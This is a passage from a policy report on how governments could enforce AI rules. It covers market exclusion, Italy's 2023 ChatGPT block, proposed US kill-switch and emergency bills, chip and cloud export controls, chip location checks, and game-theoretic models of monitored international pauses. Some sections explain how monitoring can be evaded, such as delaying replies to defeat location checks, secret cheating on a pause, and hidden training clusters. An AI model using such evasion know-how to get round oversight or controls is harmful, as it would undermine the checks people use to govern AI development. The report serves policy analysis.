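| 40% | $12 billion | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

When obeying a market's rule would lower a developer's profit everywhere, the developer obeys only if that market provides a larger share of its profit than it would lose by obeying. A market that provides 20 percent of the profit can't force the developer to give up 25 percent, but two such markets could if they imposed the same rule.

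Excluding a developer from a market is a much easier way to enforce rules that the developer can follow in that market alone. A company can add a filter only for European users, but it can't pause training only for Europe, because the same training run produces the model it sells everywhere. Exclusion therefore works well for controlling how a developer sells a model but poorly for controlling how fast it builds the next one. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the customers that a departing developer would permanently lose to rivals, which would make leaving more expensive.

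#### The threat to leave

A developer can threaten to withdraw from a market before the government excludes it. If the market provides 5 percent of the developer's profit and the government demands a testing delay, the threat is believable because the developer would be better off leaving. If the market provides 40 percent, the threat is probably a bluff, though a developer might leave even a valuable market to discourage other governments from copying the rule.

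Whether the government gives in depends on how much the country would lose without the developer. Suppose the rule would prevent $3 billion of harm a year. If a rival's model is nearly as good, losing the developer might cost local businesses and public services $1 billion, so the government can let it go. If no rival's model comes close, the loss might be $8 billion, and the government has good reason to back down. The most capable developer is therefore the hardest to exclude, at least until its rivals catch up.

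#### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It was the first to do so worldwide, but Italy had caused a national suspension three years earlier. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding more privacy information, an age check, and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

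OpenAI earned very little in Italy. When Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. But OpenAI could make the changes easily, and it had more than its Italian sales to protect because data protection authorities elsewhere in Europe were examining the same issues. A small country can therefore win a modest concession if larger ones may follow it, but Italy's success doesn't suggest that it could have made OpenAI delay its next model.

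The Italian order was also easier to carry out than the American one. OpenAI could roughly tell which country its users were in from their internet connections, so it blocked only users in Italy. Anthropic had to sort people by nationality, which it could not tell from their connections.

### Emergency powers proposed in Congress

Several American bills would give officials an explicit power to stop a model, so that they would not have to stretch export law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals:

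- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.
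- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.
- Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

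The FRONTIER Act would fill the largest gap in the June order, because it covers internal use by American staff as well as by foreigners. It would also let officials act before any damage occurs, whereas Lieu's shutdown power applies only once an incident has begun. But officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult when only the developer has studied the model. They would therefore need audits and incident reports to give them that evidence in time to use the emergency power.

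A duty to keep a working off switch is easy to meet for a hosted model but may be impossible to meet for an open-weight one, so applying it to open-weight models could amount to a ban on publishing them.

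## Control of chips and cloud computing

Governments can't recall an open-weight model, but they may be able to stop its developer from training a better one by limiting access to computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make. This makes computing power a chokepoint, an input that developers need and few actors control.

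Chips are much easier to withhold than the other inputs to AI development. A researcher who changes jobs takes her ideas with her, and anyone can copy a dataset, but a chip in use by one developer isn't available to another. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use.

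### From chip-making equipment to rented computing

The supply chain for AI chips begins with the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML builds scanners that print circuits onto silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron in Japan makes other essential tools. Each company needs its own government's permission for sensitive exports. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, use these machines to make chips that other companies design. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading AI chips on general sale. Data centre operators buy the chips, and many of them rent out the computing power over the internet.

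The US government has some leverage at every link in the chip supply chain, partly through its foreign direct product rules. These extend American export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, so TSMC may need a US licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. Allies may still resist because their companies lose sales. The Dutch company ASML, for example, expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

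Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect more slowly than controls on cloud computing, but their effects can last longer. A foundry that can't buy a lithography scanner makes fewer chips in later years, and a country that wants to build its own advanced scanners may need many years to do so. A developer that loses a cloud rental contract loses computing power immediately, but it can look for another data centre the next day.

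### What each instrument can detect

Officials have two established instruments, licences and blacklists, and are adding others that follow a chip after its sale.

| Instrument | What it detects | Whom it can stop | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sales that a supplier declares | Law-abiding suppliers and their customers | Long in use |
| Blacklists of buyers | Orders from a named company | Known offenders, until they buy through a new company | Long in use |
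| Identity checks by cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and who owns the customer | Customers of data centres that cooperate | New US duties since November 2026 |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared location | Smugglers and dishonest resellers | Early commercial use |
| Chip features that report or limit use | Large training runs, or use without a permit | Potentially anyone, including the chip's owner | Mostly proposals |

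A trusted server can use the speed of light to check how far away a chip is. A server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. The check doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

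The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, has called mandatory chip-security features "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. The announcement makes the claim of infeasibility less convincing, though a determined smuggler may be able to defeat software that works for cooperative customers.

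Features that limit how a chip can be used would go further. A chip could be built to stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, or to work only in clusters below a certain size. The size limit would prevent large training runs without affecting small users. These features would let a government stop a developer that already owned all its hardware. But a thief who stole the permit keys could also stop developers, and foreign customers would have a strong reason to buy chips elsewhere.

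### The H200 licences

American chip policy towards China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on China. In July, about a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, officials promised to approve the sales. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restrictions "a negotiating chip" in trade talks.

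In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy the much faster H200. Officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits, and the government would collect a 25 percent duty on each H200 (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). The duty gave the government a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to police.

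The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, set the conditions in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could send China and Macau at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers, and it had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

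By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. Lau and colleagues report that the approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the licensing records described these orders as "not shipped".

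Few H200s seem to have left for China later either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that exports had begun but were "minimal" (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). One possible reason is that Chinese regulators had considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips. American officials had already authorised far more exports, so the low number of shipments is poor evidence that American controls worked.

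### The Megaspeed investigation

In 2024, US federal officials began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. It blacklisted six other companies at the same time, including a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. Megaspeed and Alibaba deny wrongdoing.

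Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. This sequence doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Officials acted only after the Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Huang, of working for China. China rejects the accusation.

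Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been trying to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Diplomacy and Nvidia's influence could both have delayed the case, but the public record does not show how much each mattered. These were the first additions to the blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), so the delay was not unique to Megaspeed.

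The listing may change little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the department had left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect. The bureau answered that its existing rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports the bureau's reading for advanced chips and adds that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. But Megaspeed's main supplier had stopped selling to it long before the listing.

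### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the bureau published a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes.

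The bureau measures this amount in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit, 12 million units, equals 758 Nvidia H200s or 334 of the newer B200s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which New York's RAISE Act starts to apply. A Chinese developer that stays below the limit therefore can't train a frontier model in one data centre. Spreading the training across several doesn't avoid the limit, because the bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share work.

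A cluster this small uses only about a megawatt of electricity, so officials can't expect to spot it from outside and rely on sellers to find out who rents the chips. A seller has to collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, since a data centre needs permission before it starts renting them to restricted customers.

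Before the rule, Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, this requirement could leave almost 4,900 for Chinese customers, many times the new limit.

The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips. TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips that foreign foundries make to Chinese designs.

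A Chinese company could still rent chips in the United States, where the rule does not apply. The rule also fits poorly with the H200 licences. If all 879,868 approved chips match the H200, their combined performance is about 1,160 times the limit for a foreign data centre, and Chinese companies would own the chips rather than rent them.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because the bureau had long advised that cloud computing was a service outside export law. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, but the bill has not become law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A cloud company that challenged the rule in court could quote the bureau's earlier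 advice.

### Lobbying and the defence bill

Congress is trying to make the controls harder for an administration to relax. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a campaign that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before suppliers could sell them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

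A year later, Nvidia's influence had weakened. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the new defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.
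- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips that suppliers send abroad, either by location or through inventory checks.
- The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over chip-making equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies' sales. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing equipment already in China, so companies could do that work with US permission.

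Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. The agreement greatly improves the measures' chances, because opponents now have to persuade Congress to reopen a package that its leaders want to pass.

Enforcement seems to have depended on who had the president's attention as well as on the danger of the chips. Huang won two relaxations of the controls after courting Trump. In November 2026, after Huang had resigned over the affair that prompted the security concerns, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him and assured it that his return posed no threat to national security. An official considering action against Nvidia would know that the president backed Huang. But the government had other reasons for leniency, including China's control of rare-earth minerals, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell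 chips out of China.

Confusion also weakened the controls. The bureau suspended a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025 before it had a replacement. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours stricter controls, says the Commerce Department later acknowledged that the suspension had let Chinese companies buy high-end components without a licence for over a year.

### Whether chip controls could bind American developers

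Current policy mostly helps American developers get chips. The January rule protects their orders from delay, and the November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from a new licence requirement in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, provided their suppliers file monthly reports. Chip controls may still make American developers safer indirectly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger, so slowing Chinese rivals could give American laboratories time, which they would have to choose to use for testing.

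The government would probably need a new law to restrict a developer at home, because a chip in a Texas data centre has not been exported. Congress could require a permit to buy or operate a large cluster. Refusing a developer more chips would limit its growth but leave it with the chips it already has. Suppose a laboratory owns 500,000 chips and plans to double that number every year. If its supply stops, it will have half the planned number after one year and a quarter after two, but it can still train and run models on the 500,000 it owns.

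Developers that rent computing power are easier to stop than those that own it, because their cloud provider can end their access. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so neither Nvidia nor a cloud provider could cut it off. It still relies on outside foundries to make new chips, and the government could stop those chips at the border. To stop Google from using the chips it already has, officials would need an order to shut down its data centres, or the chips would need to have been built to run only with a valid permit.

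Asking cloud providers to police developers creates conflicts of interest. Google and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it and compete with it. They might overlook a violation that made their investment more valuable, or report a rival too eagerly. A government could avoid some of these conflicts by requiring both owners and renters of large computing clusters to report them to a regulator. The reports would help auditors check whether a developer had declared all its training runs, including those for models it never released, but they would not prevent violations by themselves.

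### How the chokepoint weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. That drop would take less than three years at the fast end of the interval and almost eight at the slow end. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so newer training methods may have changed the pace.

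These savings weaken controls on any particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, because more and more people can afford the computation it requires. They do less to help a lagging developer catch the leader, which can use the same methods with more chips. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead for some years than at preventing a particular dangerous ability from spreading.

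Developers can also shift computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a developer who uses a model trained with 10^24 operations to match one trained with 10^26, by letting the smaller model reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. Compressed models can run on consumer hardware, without a cloud provider.

Chips still matter after this shift, because a model that makes a hundred attempts at each problem needs far more computation every time someone uses it. But a training run usually needs thousands of closely linked chips, while a company can answer its customers' questions from many separate data centres, each below the November rule's limit. Cloud providers would also have to check millions of small requests instead of a few large contracts. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found that fifteen could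 draw on technology already used commercially. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

Chinese chip makers also weaken the controls. A former congressman who opposes the three bills writes in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls with the 1998 American limits on satellite exports, which led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. The comparison is a fair warning, but China was already trying to make its own chips, so the controls didn't necessarily cause Huawei's growth.

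In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025), which supports the controls, argued that restrictions on equipment and high-speed memory had kept Chinese companies from making advanced AI chips at scale. It said Huawei had depended on chips obtained illegally from Taiwan and that Huawei's next design was less capable than the one before. Counting the chips Huawei ships can't settle the disagreement, because developers need more chips if each one is slower. If the committee is right about the bottleneck, limits on equipment will last longer than limits on finished chips, and the Match Act matters more than the argument over the H200.

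## Agreements between states that rivals would join and keep

The United States can slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but that doesn't make them follow a safety rule, and China has even less power over American laboratories. A rule for both countries would have to come from an agreement, and no court could make either of them keep it. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that accept its jurisdiction, and either country can veto any UN Security Council attempt to enforce a judgment. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

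A great power keeps an agreement only while it prefers keeping it to breaking or leaving it. The model of joining and obeying a regime has similar conditions, but it assumes that someone can collect a fine.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving or cheating, no outsider would gain by joining, and the members would carry out any punishment they threaten. Such treaties often have few members, because outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without contributing.

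Suppose each of ten identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. No country acts alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. If four countries sign a treaty to make the cuts, each gains 0.5. None of them leaves, because the other three would then lose by continuing and would stop. But a fifth country would not join, because it already gets 4 without cutting and would get only 1.5 as a member. The treaty stays at four members, although every country would gain 6.5 if all ten took part.

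To get rivals to join an agreement, its members have to change what outsiders gain or lose, because stricter rules for the members themselves won't bring anyone in. Two leading AI powers have an easier task. If either leaves, the other can start racing again, so neither can benefit from the other's restraint without restraining itself. That threat works only if each can see the other leaving in time to respond.

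### Whether a good record of compliance means much

Most states keep most of their treaties, and scholars disagree about why. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, the time it takes to make the promised changes, and governments' lack of the money, skill or control over their own companies needed to keep their promises. They expected openness and practical help to improve compliance more than sanctions would.

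George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with treaties looks high because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A country that never planned to build a weapon will comply with a ban on it. When a treaty requires sacrifice, a state gains more by cheating, so the other members need a stronger threat to deter it.

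Each side is probably right about a different kind of AI promise. A government that promises to keep its companies' agents out of foreign networks may break that promise by accident, since companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Shared tests and technical help would make such breaches rarer. But nobody gathers 100,000 chips and trains a forbidden model by accident. A pause in frontier training would also be a very deep commitment, so the argument made by Downs and his co-authors applies better to it.

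### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that self-interest would drive every state to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this claim with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

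Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The frontrunner's chance follows a logistic function, rising smoothly from 50 percent with no lead towards 100 percent as the lead grows. It is 73 percent when the lead equals the uncertainty.

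A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. C has no upper limit, whereas in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster was never worse than a hated rival's victory.

For example, suppose the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.1 and the winner takes everything. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard has a 27 percent chance of winning by pausing too, for an expected payoff of 0.27. If it races instead, its chance rises to 62 percent and its expected payoff is 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 2.79. The table gives the same calculation for each situation.

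| State | Its rival | Chance of winning if it races | Chance of winning if it pauses | It pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Pauses | 92% | 73% | 0.39 |
| Frontrunner | Races | 73% | 38% | 4.31 |
| Laggard | Pauses | 62% | 27% | 2.79 |
| Laggard | Races | 27% | 8% | 13.42 |

If C is below 2.79, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, so the frontrunner races too. Between 2.79 and 4.31, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 4.31, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too, so a moratorium is in both states' interest even without a penalty for racing.

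The laggard is the main obstacle to a joint pause. If the lead doubles to 0.2, there is a range, from 1.35 to 3.56, in which the frontrunner pauses alone and the laggard races to overtake it. A pause becomes easier when winning matters less or when the states know less about how to build superintelligence. With the original lead, the laggard's threshold for a joint pause falls from 2.79 to 1.65 if W drops to 0.7, or to 1.19 if this uncertainty doubles instead.

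The model favors a moratorium by assuming that if two states pause, one of them still wins the race, without any danger. A real pause would postpone the prize and might not make it safe. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls. These are better evidence of public concern than of how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests he puts W close to 1.

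#### A danger that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion by assuming that the race has already begun. In this model, a state that waits doesn't prevent a dangerous deployment, because its rival deploys anyway at the same risk.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of going safely, and each state loses 500 if it goes wrong. The state that loses the race gets none of the prize. A state that deploys first expects half the prize, minus 10 for deployment and 250 for the danger. A state that waits also expects to lose 250, because its rival deploys. The expected loss from the danger is the same either way, so each state wants to go first whenever the prize is above 20. But deploying leaves the state better off overall only if the prize is above 520. Between 20 and 520, both states rush to deploy even though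 they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger loss from failure would widen the region without deterring either state.

Roussel and colleagues think waiting makes the world safer, because a careful state may still win, while Tan thinks it doesn't, because a careless state will deploy anyway. An agreement can help only if it changes what each state expects its rival to do. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would do this, since it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

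He suggests sharing the prize. In the example, promising the loser 49 percent would delay deployment until the two states together expected to gain from it. But a state that had won a decisive advantage could break this promise too, so sharing would probably have to begin before any state had that advantage.

### Why time to respond runs out

Even if both states prefer a pause to a race, each would do better still by secretly advancing while the other waits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) asks how much monitoring would prevent this, and for how long the two states would be willing to pay for it. The game has four steps:

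1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country pauses or secretly advances.
4. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country chooses between restarting its own programme and continuing to wait.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. The victim's threat to restart is believable because restarting gives it 1.0 rather than 0.6. If q is the chance of discovery in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, so pausing is at least as good as cheating when q is 32 percent or more.

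"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap narrows. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. This gives inspectors less time to find the secret programme, so they need more resources.

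| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The model gives racing a payoff of 1.0, so after 18.9 months neither country would pay for enough monitoring, even though the gap between them would be as wide as on the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The agreement could last only until month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its programme. It could last until month 25.5 if both countries made a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research, because safer cooperation is worth more to both.

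Because the window shrinks as computing power grows, another possible remedy is to limit new chips. In the model, if computing power stopped growing, the follower would need somewhat more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would no longer shrink during the pause. But the same chips serve ordinary customers, so this limit would cost both countries far more than a pause in research.

Agreement is harder between near equals. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is possible in that case at the original cost of monitoring, though one could start at half that cost. The two countries might therefore find it easier to agree while one is clearly ahead, which is also when the leader is most confident of winning.

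Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep either. When Gan replaces his mild assumptions about risk with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival win than restart the race. Its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

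Gan stresses that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative. The game covers one review of the agreement, without later renewals, and its inspectors never raise a false alarm. Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his simulation the original leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Even with enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, a cheat would succeed 68 percent of the time, a risk that a government worried about its survival would hardly accept. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. The general finding that a pause gets harder to police if both sides keep adding computing power is more reliable.

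### What missile inspectors could check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best-known precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and visited sites at short notice. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors at the gate of a plant in the other. At Votkinsk in Russia, Americans could measure and X-ray large containers as they left the factory, so they didn't need to see its production lines. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

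The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had given each side good evidence about the other's old missiles, but they could not ensure that either side would keep wanting the treaty.

Software is harder to inspect than missiles, which are large and have one purpose. A model's weights fit on a few drives, and anyone who has them can copy them. A data centre can both serve customers and train a forbidden model, and it looks the same from outside whichever it is doing. Inspectors who examined the code could learn secrets that would help their own country. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten a state's security.

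The usual answer is to inspect hardware instead. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his test case, the United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. The comparison with the INF Treaty works well for new chips, because they leave a few factories much as missiles left Votkinsk, but less well for chips that companies have already bought and moved. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller sites as algorithms improve. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a hidden cluster can do after two years what would have taken eight times as many chips at the start.

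Inspections can also increase the danger late in a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to rush while both sides are far from the finish, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, however, a state that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Making it costly to stay outside

Inspections apply only to states that have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave other states reasons to join. Its members banned trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later banned imports from those countries of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. In 1990, members also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every UN member state eventually joined. Barrett emphasises that the trade bans were credible because members had their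 own reason to apply them, which was to keep production from moving to non-members.

Chips resemble the ozone-depleting chemicals in that only a few companies make them, and members of an agreement could refuse to sell them to outsiders. But the big chemical companies could profit from the ban by selling substitutes, while a developer has nothing to sell in place of the model it gives up. Customs officers could also test a refrigerator for the chemicals. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, but decided this was impractical. Banning cars designed with a forbidden model would raise the same difficulty, because the cars wouldn't contain the model.

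William Nordhaus avoided this problem in his 2015 proposal for climate clubs. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however polluting their production was. In his simulations, small tariffs drew most regions into the club when the carbon price was modest, but were much less effective when it was high.

An AI club could use the same kind of tariff, with the same weakness. Suppose a country sells $500 billion of goods a year to the members. A 3 percent tariff costs its exporters about $15 billion a year if they absorb all of it. That might persuade the country to accept audits and incident reports, but not to give up a lead that it expects to bring hundreds of billions of dollars or military superiority. A large outsider can also retaliate, so members may hesitate to punish it. In September 2026, according to Mint's *US-China AI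 hotline?*, the United States and China had just agreed on a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs, which either could threaten to abandon in retaliation.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its own regulators held developers to common standards. Certified countries would refuse goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Applying these bans could be a condition of certification.

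Civil aviation works in a similar way. An international organisation audits national aviation authorities, and a country can keep out airlines whose home authority supervises them poorly. This gives airlines a reason to want competent regulators at home. A similar arrangement could give AI developers that depend on foreign sales the same incentive, and the certifier would need to audit only national regulators, not every laboratory.

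But officials can stop a plane when it lands, while nobody can easily tell which AI helped make a product. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a state could continue its most dangerous research in a military programme. And if the body refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up American models and perhaps American chips. Certification therefore looks more useful for stopping developers from moving to lax countries after the leading powers have agreed than for getting those powers to agree.

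### Deterrence through threats of sabotage

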